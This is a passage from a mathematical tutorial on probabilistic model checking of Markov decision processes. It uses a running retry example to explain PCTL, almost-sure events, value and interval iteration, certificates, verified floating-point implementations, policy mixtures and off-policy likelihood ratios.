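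In the running example, s0 doesn't satisfy P≥0.7[F success], because "always risk" succeeds with probability only 0.5. It doesn't satisfy P<0.7[F success] either, because "always safe" succeeds with probability 0.75. The negation of the second formula, ¬P<0.7[F success], means that some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.7, and it is true in s0.

PCTL formulas can contain other PCTL formulas. Forejt and colleagues give the example of a system that, whenever it is down, will with probability 1 reach a state from which its chance of staying up for 100 time units is greater than 0.99. The inner bound defines a set of states, and the outer bound applies to the probability of reaching that set, so nesting raises no new question of measurability.

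However, a state satisfies a probability bound only if the bound holds under every policy. Under "always risk", s1 leads to success in the next step with probability 0.5. But s1 does not satisfy P≥0.5[X success], because another policy could choose "safe" there, which leads to success with probability 0.3. This is also true when the formula is part of a larger one, because each bound is checked against all policies separately.

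PCTL allows only one temporal operator directly inside each P, so it can't directly bound the probability of an event such as G F B. We can instead put a whole LTL formula inside a single P, as in P≥0.9[G F charging]. The LTL formula specifies the event, and P≥0.9 means that its probability must be at least 0.9.

### Probability 1 and certainty

Under "always safe", the task ends with probability 1, even though the policy also allows the endless-retry path, on which the task never ends. An event is almost sure if it has probability 1, and certain if it contains every path that the policy allows.

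"Never reach failure" has probability 1 exactly when no allowed path reaches failure. If an allowed path does reach failure, it does so after finitely many steps, and the cylinder of that finite path has positive probability, so the probability of never failing is below 1. The same argument applies to any requirement whose violations all show up after finitely many steps, called a safety property. "The task ends" can have probability 1 even if some allowed path never ends, because no finite path is enough to violate it.

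Bustan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pair of two-state chains. In the first, state a leads to a or b with probability 1/2 each, and b always leads back to a. The path that alternates a, b, a, b, … is possible but has probability 0. In the second chain, a always leads to b, and the same path has probability 1.

Whether we can ignore an endless path also depends on whether chance or the policy keeps it going. In the running example, the system returns to s0 only by chance, so the endless-retry path has probability 0 under every policy. If we add an action "wait" that always leads from s0 back to s0, a policy that always waits follows one endless path with probability 1. To show that the task ends almost surely under every allowed policy, we would have to rule out such policies.

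Parker notes that in a finite Markov chain, whether such an event is almost sure depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. If "safe" led back to s0 with probability 0.99 instead of 0.6, the task would still end almost surely under "always safe", but it would take 100 attempts on average instead of 2.5.

This can fail in infinite chains. The earlier continue-or-stop system can stop at every step, but with probability 1/2 it never does. Bertrand, Fearnley and Schewe (2012) discuss a PCTL formula for behaviour of this kind:

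P>0[G (¬a ∧ P>0[X a])]

It means that, with positive probability, a never happens even though it could always happen at the next step. No finite chain satisfies it, because the positive probabilities of a happening next have a smallest value ε. The probability of avoiding a for n steps, while a remains possible at each step, is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows.

### Costs, returns and averages

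A random variable is a function X that assigns a number to each path, such as its total cost, and for which "X is at most r" is an event for every real number r. Its expectation is its average over all paths, weighted by the path measure.

In the running example, Forejt and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each visit to s0, 1 to "go", 2 to each visit to s1, 1 to "safe" and 4 to "risk". An attempt therefore costs 5 with "safe" and 8 with "risk". Under "always safe", the system makes at least n attempts with probability 0.6ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected number of attempts is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 and the expected cost is 12.5. Under "always risk", the cost is always 8.

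The same measure gives the distribution of the cost. Under "always safe", the cost exceeds 20 if the system makes at least five attempts, which has probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13.

The total cost is infinite on the endless-retry path, but this doesn't affect the expected total cost because the path has probability 0. The expected cost of reaching success is different, because Forejt and colleagues define the cost of reaching a target as infinite on every path that never reaches it. "Always safe" ends in failure with probability 0.25, so its expected cost of reaching success is infinite.

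A discounted return is the sum of γⁿrₙ over all steps n, where rₙ is the reward at step n and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In a finite MDP the rewards are bounded, so the sum converges on every path. The return is at most r exactly when, for every k = 1, 2, 3, …, the partial sums eventually stay below r + 1/k. Each partial sum depends on only finitely many steps, and the condition involves only countably many partial sums and values of k, so the paths that satisfy it form an event.

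The long-run average reward is not defined on every path, because the average may not converge. For example, if the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on, the average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. We can instead use the limit inferior or the limit superior, which are the lowest and highest values the average keeps returning to. Both are defined on every path, and both are random variables. The event that the average converges also has a probability, which is 1 for every finite-memory policy on a finite MDP.

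### A set with no probability

The running example has only countably many paths, because each one either returns to s0 forever or returns some finite number of times and then ends. Each path by itself is an event, because it is the intersection of its cylinders. Every set of paths is therefore a countable union of events, so it has a probability.

With uncountably many paths, this is no longer true. Consider an MDP with a single state and two actions, heads and tails, and a policy that chooses between them by flipping a fair coin at every step. Put two paths in the same class if they differ at only finitely many steps. The axiom of choice implies that there is a set V containing exactly one path from each class.

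For each finite set F of steps, let V_F be the set we get by swapping heads and tails at the steps in F on every path in V. Every path differs from the one representative of its class at a finite set of steps, so it lies in exactly one V_F. The sets V_F therefore split the path space into countably many disjoint pieces.

Suppose V has a probability v. Swapping heads and tails at a few steps turns each sufficiently long cylinder into another of the same length and probability. Since the cylinders determine the measure, swapping doesn't change the probability of any event, so every V_F also has probability v. The probabilities of the pieces must add up to 1. But infinitely many copies of v add up to 0 if v is 0 and to infinity if v is positive, so V has no probability.

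No practical specification describes a set like V, because the proof gives no rule for deciding which paths belong to it. Specifications use countable operations to combine conditions on steps, states and numerical thresholds. Bertrand and colleagues mention that some sets of paths are not measurable, but that the sets they need for PCTL are simple enough to be measurable. Proving that non-measurable sets exist also requires some use of the axiom of choice. Robert Solovay showed in 1970, under a mild assumption about large cardinals, that the weaker axiom of dependent choice is consistent with every set of coin-toss sequences being measurable.

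### Comparing several path measures

Other ordinary requirements fail to be events because they compare probabilities. "Always safe succeeds more often than always risk" compares the probability of success under two path measures. Similarly, a fairness rule might require a loan system to approve two groups of applicants with equal probability. Each run has only one applicant and one outcome, so no single run can violate this rule, and there is no set of "good" paths whose probability we could calculate.

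Requirements that relate several executions are called hyperproperties. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, discuss a system whose starting state encodes a secret. An observer who can estimate how often the system terminates should learn nothing about the secret. An earlier logic, HyperPCTL, expresses this for Markov chains by requiring the same probability of termination from every pair of initial states s and s′:

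∀s ∀s′. (init(s) ∧ init(s′)) → P(F terminate from s) = P(F terminate from s′)

In an MDP, the environment's choices may also supply the secret during the run. Dimitrova and colleagues therefore introduce Probabilistic Hyper Logic (PHL), which has variables for policies. A PHL formula can require that any two policies with the same public inputs lead to the same probability of termination, whatever their secret inputs are.

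PHL can also compare the effects of actions. In one example, a car may enter the opposite lane while another car is approaching. The formula requires two policies that differ only in whether the car makes this move, and an accident must be more probable under the policy that makes it. Each accident probability is the probability of an ordinary reachability event, and the formula adds the comparison.

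A PCTL bound on an MDP also refers to all policies, but we can check it against each policy separately. In PHL, the condition on one policy can depend on another, which makes verification much harder. Dimitrova and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every PHL formula. They offer two partial methods for a fragment of the logic. One replaces the separate policies with a single combined policy with more information than any of them, so a universal formula that holds for all combined policies also holds for the separate ones. The other searches for counterexamples among policies with limited memory.

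The problem becomes decidable if the variables range only over deterministic memoryless policies, because a finite MDP has finitely many of them. The running example has two, with success probabilities 0.75 and 0.5, so it does not meet the requirement that all policies have the same probability of success.

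## How is the probability of an outcome computed for one policy?

Under "always safe", we found the probability of success, 0.75, by adding up a geometric series with one term for each possible number of returns. This worked because there are few ways to reach success. In a chain with thousands of states, the paths to a target branch and loop in too many ways to list, so we write one equation for each state instead.

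### First-step equations

Suppose the policy has finite memory, so that its induced Markov chain is finite. Let P(s, s′) be the chain's transition probability from s to s′. Let T be a set of target states, and let x(s) be the reachability probability of T from s, which is the probability that a run starting in s ever visits T.

If s is in T, then x(s) = 1. Otherwise we sort the paths that reach T by their first step. Those that go to s′ first form a union of disjoint cylinders, and the product formula for each cylinder begins with the factor P(s, s′). Without this factor, what remains is the probabilities of the finite paths from s′ to T, which add up to x(s′). Therefore

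x(s) = Σₛ′ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

For "always safe", with success as the target, the equations are

x(s0) = x(s1)

x(s1) = 0.3 · 1 + 0.1 · x(failure) + 0.6 · x(s0)

No path leads from failure to success, so x(failure) = 0. This leaves x(s1) = 0.3 + 0.6 · x(s1), so x(s1) = 0.75. For "always risk", x(s1) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5.

Under the first-try policy, the first attempt has the value 0.38 + 0.36 · 0.75 = 0.65, because later attempts follow "always safe". The operator who tosses a weighted coin before the run also gets 0.6 · 0.75 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.65, because the two policies have the same path measure.

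Expected costs satisfy similar equations, with the cost of the current step added. Under "always safe", c(s0) = 2 + c(s1) and c(s1) = 3 + 0.6 · c(s0), so c(s0) = 12.5, as before.

### Why the answer is the least solution

We set x(failure) to 0 because failure never leads to success. The equation for failure is only x(failure) = x(failure), which holds when x(failure) is any number c. The other equations then give x(s0) = x(s1) = 0.75 + 0.25c, so there are infinitely many solutions. If c = 1, every state has the value 1. Giving every state the value 1 solves the equations for any chain, because an average of ones is one.

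The reachability probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution. To prove this, let xₙ(s) be the probability of reaching T from s within n steps. Then x₀ is 1 on T and 0 elsewhere, and xₙ₊₁ = B(xₙ), where B is the one-step operator. B gives every state in T the value 1 and every other state the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. B is monotone, meaning that raising some of the input values never lowers any output value.

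Let y be any non-negative solution. Then y ≥ x₀, so y = B(y) ≥ B(x₀) = x₁, and in the same way y ≥ xₙ for every n. The event "reach T" is the union of the increasing events "reach T within n steps", so xₙ tends to x. Therefore y ≥ x.

To make the solution unique, we set the value of every state that cannot reach T to 0. We find these states by searching backwards from T, repeatedly adding any state with a transition into the set found so far. When no more states can be added, the states outside the set are those that cannot reach T. The search depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability.

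Suppose two solutions still differed, and take a state where the difference between them is largest. The difference there is the average of the differences at its successors. None of those can be larger, so they all equal it. By the same argument, the difference stays the same along any path from that state, including one that leads to T. But both solutions are 1 on T, so their difference there is 0, which is a contradiction.

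### Deadlines

The values xₙ also answer questions with a deadline. For "always safe", starting from 0 in both s0 and s1, they are:

| Steps allowed | Success from s0 | Success from s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

An attempt takes two steps, so the probability of success within two attempts is 0.48.

If the run must also avoid some set of states until it reaches the target, we give those states the value 0 in every round. When there is no deadline, Forejt and colleagues replace the transitions out of each forbidden state with a loop back to that state and then solve an ordinary reachability problem.

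The number of rounds equals the deadline, so a deadline of 1,000,000 steps takes a million rounds, even though the number has only seven digits. Forejt and colleagues point out that the running time is exponential in the length of the formula if we measure the deadline by its number of digits.

### Behaviour in the long run

Events such as "visit B infinitely often" don't depend on any fixed number of steps, but in a finite chain we can reduce them to reachability. A bottom strongly connected component, or bottom component, is a set of states that can all reach one another and that no transition leaves. Under "always safe", success and failure each form a bottom component. The states s0 and s1 can reach each other, but they don't form a bottom component because a run can leave them.

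In a finite chain, almost every path enters a bottom component and then visits all of its states infinitely often.

For the first half, we start by showing that a bottom component is reachable from every state. Whenever a run can reach a state from which it cannot return, we move it there. Each move shrinks the set of states the run can still reach, so there can be only finitely many moves, and after the last one the run is in a bottom component. Let I be a number of steps within which a run can enter a bottom component from any state, and let η be the smallest positive transition probability. From any state, the run enters a bottom component within the next I steps with probability at least ηᴵ. The probability that it has not entered one after nI steps is therefore at most (1 − ηᴵ)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows.

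*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) proves this bound for a class of MDPs that includes all finite Markov chains. The bound can be very loose. For "always safe", I is 2 and η is 0.1, so the bound on the probability of still being undecided after n attempts is 0.99ⁿ, while the true probability is 0.6ⁿ.

For the second half, the same argument, with any state t in the bottom component as the target, shows that the run reaches t with probability 1. The lecture notes *Recurrence and transience* then use the Markov property to show that the run visits t infinitely often with probability 1, because after each visit the chain behaves as if it had restarted from t. Since the component has finitely many states, with probability 1 the run visits all of them infinitely often.

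The probability of visiting B infinitely often therefore equals the probability of reaching a bottom component that contains a state of B. The probability of eventually staying in B forever equals the probability of reaching a bottom component that lies entirely inside B.

Suppose an operator sends the system back to s0 for a new task after every success and every failure. All four states then form one bottom component. Under "always safe", the system succeeds and fails infinitely often with probability 1. This would be true even if each attempt had a one-in-a-billion probability of failing.

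### Pairing the chain with an automaton

Some events depend on more of the past than the current state shows. One example under the 60/40 policy is "the system takes the risk and ends in success", or F risk ∧ F G success. Once a run is in the success state, we can't tell from the state whether it got there by "safe" or by "risk".

We can keep track of this with a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula. Forejt and colleagues work through a similar one, with three states:

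- q0 means that the run has not taken the risk.
- q1 means that it has taken the risk, but the last step the automaton read did not start in success.
- q2 means that it has taken the risk, and the last step did start in success.

The automaton accepts a path that visits q1 only finitely often and q2 infinitely often, so its single acceptance pair is L = {q1}, K = {q2}.

Each state of the product chain pairs a chain state with an automaton state, and the product starts in (s0, q0). When the run takes an action in s and moves to s′, the automaton reads s and the action and changes state. The product transition has the same probability as the original transition. For example, "risk" followed by success leads from (s1, q0) to (success, q1) with probability 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2. The product then moves to (success, q2) and stays there.

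Because the automaton is deterministic, each path of the original chain corresponds to exactly one path of the product, with the same probability. A nondeterministic automaton might have several runs on the same path, so the product would again contain choices without probabilities.

A run visits every state of its bottom component infinitely often, so the component determines whether the automaton accepts. The component is accepting if, for some pair (L, K), it contains no state from L and at least one from K. The product has four reachable bottom components:

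| Bottom component | What happened | Probability | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (success, q0) | success without risk | 0.28125 | no |
| (failure, q0) | failure without risk | 0.09375 | no |
| (failure, q1) | failure after risk | 0.3125 | no |
| (success, q2) | success after risk | 0.3125 | yes |

Each probability is the solution of a first-step equation. In the last row, an attempt returns to s0 with probability 0.36 and reaches the outcome without returning with probability 0.2, so y = 0.36y + 0.2, which gives y = 0.3125.

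This method works for any LTL formula or omega-regular event. Its main drawback is that the automaton's number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Forejt and colleagues note that in practice both the formula and its automaton are usually much smaller than the model.

### How value iteration can stop too early

Solving the equations exactly can be slow when there are millions of them. Model checkers often use value iteration instead, which computes x₀, x₁, x₂, … and stops when two successive vectors differ by less than a chosen threshold. For "always safe" and a threshold of 0.001, it stops after 25 steps and gives 0.748 for s0. The error of about 0.0016 is larger than the threshold, but small enough for most purposes.

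Suppose that at each step of a chain, an undecided run succeeds with probability 0.0001, fails with probability 0.0001, and otherwise stays undecided. Success and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of eventual success is 0.5. After one step, the computed probability has risen from 0 to 0.0001. This change is below the stopping threshold of 0.001, so value iteration stops and returns 0.0001.

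After n steps, the value is 0.5 · (1 − 0.9998ⁿ), and the remaining error is always 4,999 times the last change. If we stop when the change falls below 10⁻⁶, we get about 0.495 after some 23,000 steps. Forejt and colleagues suggest that testing the relative change may be more reliable for very small probabilities. With a threshold of 0.001, that test would stop here after about 900 steps, at 0.083. A small change can mean either that the values are nearly right or that the chain is slow, and neither test distinguishes the two cases.

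A chain can be slow even if none of its transition probabilities are small. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, by Baier, Klein and colleagues, describes a row of states in which a run moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise goes back to the start. To reach the end of a 20-step row, the run has to move forward 20 times in succession, which has a probability of about one in a million on each try.

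Widely used tools have made errors of this kind. Baier and colleagues tested a 41-state model whose true answer is 0.5. The model checker MRMC returned 0, and PRISM returned about 0.1943. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) uses a small MDP whose true answer is 0.75. PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and 0.7497 with a threshold of 10⁻⁸.

How often this matters in practice is less clear. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that value iteration has met the requested precision on most case studies. But a user who doesn't know the true value can't tell whether their own model is an exception.

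### Bounds from below and above

Haddad and Monmege's solution is interval iteration, which applies the one-step operator to two vectors. The lower one starts at 0 and the upper one at 1, except that both are 1 at target states and 0 at states that cannot reach the target. Since the operator is monotone, the true values always lie between the two vectors. We stop when the gap is small enough.

The lower value after n steps is the probability that the run has reached the target. The upper value is 1 minus the probability that it has reached a state from which the target is unreachable. The gap between them is the probability that the run has done neither, and it tends to 0 because almost every path enters a bottom component.

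In the slow chain, the lower value after n steps is 0.5 · (1 − 0.9998ⁿ) and the upper value is 0.5 · (1 + 0.9998ⁿ). The gap between them is 0.9998ⁿ, which takes about 34,500 steps to fall to 0.001. The midpoint of the two values is 0.5 from the beginning, but only because success and failure are equally likely in this chain.

We must first set the value of every state that cannot reach the target to 0. If failure started at 1 in the upper vector under "always safe", it would stay at 1, and the upper values for s0 and s1 would never fall below 1. When we maximise over policies in an MDP, end components cause a similar problem and need further preparation.

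We can also use interval bounds to check a requirement such as "success has probability at least 0.7". In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021), a state counts as meeting the requirement only if every value in its interval does. Under "always safe", the interval soon lies entirely above 0.7. If the requirement were "at least 0.75", however, the lower value would approach 0.75 without reaching it, so we would need to solve the equations exactly.

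Interval iteration can be slow. PRISM and Storm needed about 300,000 iterations on the model for which they had returned 0.7248. Quatmann and Katoen found a way to get bounds sooner. For each undecided state s, let rₖ(s) be the probability of reaching the target within k steps, and let uₖ(s) be the probability of being still undecided after k steps. Let m be the largest true reachability probability among the undecided states. A run from the state with this probability can reach the target within k steps, or it can still be undecided after k steps and reach the target later. If it is still undecided, its chance of reaching the target is at most m. Therefore

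m ≤ rₖ(s) + uₖ(s) · m, so m ≤ rₖ(s) / (1 − uₖ(s))

We don't know which state has the largest probability, so we use the largest value of this ratio over all undecided states as the upper bound. By the same argument, the smallest value is a lower bound. The slow chain has only one undecided state, and after one step the ratio is 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.5, so both bounds equal the exact answer. Interval iteration needs 34,500 steps to bring its bounds within 0.001 of each other. The gains are usually much smaller. On Quatmann and Katoen's benchmarks, the method was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

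### Certificates

Checking a bound can be much easier than finding one. If applying the one-step operator B to a non-negative vector u does not increase any of its values, so that B(u) ≤ u, then u is an upper bound on the reachability probabilities. The proof is the same as for the least solution. Since u ≥ x₀, we have u ≥ B(u) ≥ B(x₀) = x₁, and so on.

To check the bound 0.76 for "always safe", let u be 0.76 in s0 and s1, 1 in success and 0 in failure. In s1, the operator gives 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.76 = 0.756, which is below 0.76. In s0 it gives 0.76, and the other two values do not change. The probability of success is therefore at most 0.76. The same check fails for 0.74, because 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.74 = 0.744, which is above 0.74.

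We call such a vector a certificate. For the slow chain, we can confirm the upper bound 0.501 with one calculation, since 0.9998 · 0.501 + 0.0001 = 0.5009998, which is below 0.501. *Optimistic Value Iteration* uses the same check. It runs ordinary value iteration until it stops, then tests whether slightly larger values are an upper bound. If value iteration stopped at 0.0001 and we tested 0.0011, the operator would raise this to about 0.0012, so the test would fail and the iteration would continue. The method may need many retries on difficult models.

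To prove in this way that l is a lower bound, we have to show both that l ≤ B(l) and that every state with a positive value in l can reach the target. The first condition is not enough on its own, because a vector with the value 1 in every state, including failure, meets it even though the true values are lower.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a ranking function r, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. Target states may have rank 0. Any other state with a finite rank must have a successor whose rank is at least 1 lower, so following these successors leads to the target. Every state with a positive value in l must have a finite rank.

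For "always safe", we can give s1 rank 1 and s0 rank 2. Failure leads only to itself, so it can't have a finite rank, and its value in l must be 0. With this value fixed, the equations have only one solution, and repeatedly applying B to l gives increasing values that converge to it. If l is 0.74 in s0 and s1, B gives 0.744 in s1 and leaves s0 unchanged, so 0.74 is a valid lower bound. The two certificates prove that the probability of success is between 0.74 and 0.76.

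When the policy is not fixed, proving a lower bound on the highest probability also requires showing that some policy makes progress towards the target. Chatterjee and colleagues can include that policy in the certificate or derive suitable actions from l.

### Rounding and verified code

So far we have assumed exact arithmetic. Model checkers usually use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of each operation. Rounding a lower value up can push it above the true probability. The standard remedy is directed rounding, in which the processor rounds every result down for the lower vector and up for the upper one. This keeps the bounds valid but can slow or prevent convergence.

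The algorithm or the program can also contain mistakes. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report that the published pseudocode for Quatmann and Katoen's method has a subtle omission, which affects only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. They also mention that an implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards in the model checker mcsta fails to converge on some inputs.

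Kohlen and colleagues therefore used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify interval iteration from its mathematical definition down to low-level code. They first proved, for real numbers, that both vectors are valid bounds and converge to the true probabilities. With I and η as above, their theorem guarantees a gap of at most ε after I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − ηᴵ)⌉ steps. For "always safe" and ε = 0.001, this is 1,376 steps, although 28 are enough.

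They then replaced each real number with a floating-point number known to lie on the correct side of it, so they didn't have to estimate how rounding errors accumulate. They allowed only non-negative numbers because the product of two lower bounds may otherwise not be a lower bound. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) · (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 · 1. Finally, they derived code in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine instructions.

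The theorem about the finished code guarantees that the two vectors the code returns bound the true probabilities for every state. The bounds are correct no matter how many steps the program runs before stopping. The theorem does not guarantee that the gap between them will become small, since rounding might prevent this.

To test convergence and speed, Kohlen and colleagues put the code into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark instances with 1 million to 100 million states. The gap fell below 10⁻⁶ on all of them, and no run reached the ten-minute time limit. The verified code was about as fast as two unverified implementations, one in C# with ordinary rounding and one in C with directed rounding. The verified code and the C version each used about 20% more memory than the C# version.

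Chatterjee and colleagues verified a certificate checker instead. They modified Storm to produce certificates and used Isabelle to prove that the certificates' conditions imply the claimed bounds. They also generated a separate checking program from the formal proofs. It uses exact fractions, so it can detect wrong results caused by rounding, programming errors or unsound algorithms. The checks also helped them find bugs in their own implementation as they added certificates to Storm.

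Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates in the experiments. A rounding error in the last digit can break the condition B(u) ≤ u even though it hardly affects the bound. Directed rounding helped, as did smoothing, which replaces each new vector with a weighted average of the old vector and the result of the operator. Smoothing makes the values change strictly in one direction but slows convergence. The best version combined directed rounding with smoothing that gave the old vector a weight of 0.05.

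They compared this version with an exact method based on policy iteration and rational arithmetic. Each solved many instances that the other could not. With a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per run, at least one produced a valid certificate for 396 of 447 instances. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as an ordinary run with the exact method, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. Storm usually produced a certificate within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time for models with more than ten million. The verified checker usually finished within 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states, and spent much of that time reading the files.

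The verified interval iteration can therefore handle larger models. Certificates, however, let developers change the algorithm that finds the bounds without verifying it again. In both projects, some of the surrounding software remains unverified. Kohlen and colleagues rely on mcsta to build the model correctly and prepare it for interval iteration, and on a small piece of code to convert its probabilities to floating-point numbers. Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified the programs that translate a model description into an explicit MDP or that write and read the certificate files. If one of these programs changed a transition probability by mistake, the bounds could be correct for the MDP the verified code received but wrong for the one the user described.

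## How does changing the policy change the probabilities?

In the running example, an operator can toss a coin once before the run and commit to "always safe" with probability 0.6 or "always risk" with probability 0.4. The run then succeeds with probability 0.65. If the operator instead tosses the same coin at every visit to s1, the system follows the 60/40 policy. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.38 and returns to s0 with probability 0.36, so the overall probability of success x satisfies x = 0.38 + 0.36x, which gives x = 0.59375.

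The two procedures differ in their probability of success only because of the later attempts. Under both, the first attempt returns to s0 with probability 0.36, and only after "safe". An operator who tossed once must then have committed to "always safe", so the run succeeds from there with probability 0.75. A system that tosses again may take the risk, so it succeeds from there with probability only 0.59375. The total probabilities of success therefore differ by 0.36 · (0.75 − 0.59375) = 0.05625.

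A memoryless policy that plays safe with probability p succeeds with probability (0.5 − 0.2p)/(1 − 0.6p). The slope of this curve is 0.1/(1 − 0.6p)², which rises from 0.1 at "always risk" to 0.625 at "always safe". A small change in p therefore has about six times as much effect near "always safe" as near "always risk", because runs visit s1 more often and a return to s0 is more likely to lead to success.

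### Mixtures of deterministic policies

We can reproduce the 60/40 policy by randomly choosing one of infinitely many deterministic policies before the run, and we can reproduce any policy π on a finite MDP in a similar way. For every step n, we draw an independent random number uₙ, uniform between 0 and 1. Together, these numbers determine which deterministic policy we follow. To choose the action at step n after a history h, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length π(a | h), one for each action a, and take the action whose piece contains uₙ.

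Once we know all the numbers u = (u₀, u₁, …), the history determines every action, so what remains is a deterministic policy fᵤ. Since uₙ is independent of everything before step n, the probability of choosing a after h is still π(a | h). Every finite path keeps its probability, and because the cylinders determine the measure, so does every event E:

Pr^π(E) = ∫ Pr^{fᵤ}(E) du

The path measure of a randomised policy is thus a mixture of the path measures of deterministic policies. Yu proves this for universally measurable policies, following Feinberg's earlier theorem for Borel measurable ones. If π depends only on the current state and the time, so does each fᵤ. If π is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the fᵤ may still depend on the time as well.

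For the 60/40 policy, they are the policies "safe k times, then risk" for k = 0, 1, 2, …, with weights 0.4 · 0.6ᵏ. Such a policy reaches its risky attempt with probability 0.6ᵏ, and taking the risk there lowers the probability of success from 0.75 to 0.5. Overall it succeeds with probability 0.75 − 0.25 · 0.6ᵏ. The weighted sum is

Σₖ 0.4 · 0.6ᵏ · (0.75 − 0.25 · 0.6ᵏ) = 0.75 − 0.1 · Σₖ 0.36ᵏ = 0.75 − 0.15625 = 0.59375

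An average can't exceed all the values that go into it, so for any event, some deterministic policy makes it at least as likely as π does. Randomising can still help if we want an exact probability. In the example, the deterministic policies succeed with probability 0.5, 0.6, 0.66, 0.696 and so on, up to 0.75 for "always safe", so only a randomised policy can give exactly 0.65.

### Convexity

Mixing the path measures of two policies always gives the path measure of another policy. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, express this by saying that, for a fixed starting state, the set of path measures is convex. If we mix policies π and σ with weights λ and 1 − λ, the policy that produces the mixture is

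ν(a | h) = [λ · Pr^π(h) · π(a | h) + (1 − λ) · Pr^σ(h) · σ(a | h)] / [λ · Pr^π(h) + (1 − λ) · Pr^σ(h)]

The policy ν averages the action probabilities of π and σ, weighting each by the probability, given h, that the run is following that policy. Bayes' rule gives these weights. For the operator's single toss, ν is the first-try policy, because "always risk" has weight 0 after a return to s0. Averaging the action probabilities without updating the weights would give the 60/40 policy instead.

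The path measures of memoryless policies do not form a convex set, because reproducing this mixture of two memoryless policies requires a different action probability on the second visit. A memoryless policy can still match the mixture's probability for one event. With p = 15/19 (about 0.79), the probability of eventual success is also 0.65, but the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.34 instead of 0.38.

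Conversely, committing to "always safe" with probability 0.375 gives 0.59375, the same as the 60/40 policy. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) proves a general version for models in which every policy ends the run soon enough. For any policy, some mixture of d + 1 deterministic memoryless policies has the same expected totals for d different rewards.

Convexity depends on having one decision-maker who remembers everything. Suppose two robots each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. They can both go left or both go right, but they can't produce an even mixture of these two outcomes by tossing separate coins, because the coins will sometimes land differently. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) shows that the path measures of teams with separate information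 generally do not form a convex set.

### Likelihood ratios

To compare two policies on a finite path, we divide one product formula by the other. Both contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel:

ρ = Pr^π(s₀ a₀ … sₙ) / Pr^μ(s₀ a₀ … sₙ) = π(a₀ | h₀)/μ(a₀ | h₀) · … · π(aₙ₋₁ | hₙ₋₁)/μ(aₙ₋₁ | hₙ₋₁)

The path go, safe, go, risk, success has probability 0.3 under "safe once, then risk" and 0.072 under the 60/40 policy. The ratio is (1/0.6) · (1/0.4) ≈ 4.17, and we can calculate it without knowing how often either action succeeds.

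This makes it possible to evaluate a policy π using runs recorded under another policy μ, which is called off-policy evaluation. For an event E that the first n steps determine,

Pr^π(E) = E^μ[ρ · 1_E]

where E^μ is the expectation under μ, and 1_E is 1 on paths in E and 0 on the rest. We weight each recorded run in E by its ratio and divide the total by the number of runs.

Policy-gradient training uses the same cancellation. Suppose the action probabilities depend on parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The logarithm of a path's probability is a sum of terms for the policy and terms for the transitions, and only the policy's terms change with θ. If R is a run's total reward, the gradient of its expectation is

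∇E[R] = E[R · Σₖ ∇ log π_θ(aₖ | hₖ)]

A training program can estimate this from sampled runs without a model of the environment. In the example, let R be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p be the only parameter. The formula then gives the slope 0.1/(1 − 0.6p)² found above.

Off-policy evaluation requires μ to give positive probability to every action π might take, after every history π can reach. If all the recorded runs come from "always safe", every run has a ratio of 0 for "always risk". The estimated probability of success is then 0 however many runs we collect, but the true value is 0.5.

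Even when this condition holds, the estimate can be very noisy. Suppose we use runs from the 60/40 policy to evaluate "always safe". A run that plays safe on all n of its attempts has weight (1/0.6)ⁿ, and every other run has weight 0. About one run in 55,000 succeeds on its tenth attempt after playing safe every time, and its weight is 165. Success on the nth safe attempt has probability 0.18 · 0.36ⁿ⁻¹ and squared weight 1/0.36ⁿ, so each n adds 0.5 to the average squared weight. The estimate is therefore right on average but has infinite variance.

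If the policies differ at every step, the variance typically grows exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if μ chooses left or right with probability 0.5 each and π chooses left with probability 0.6, the average squared ratio is 1.04 for one step, about 50 for 100 steps and about 10¹⁷ for 1,000 steps.

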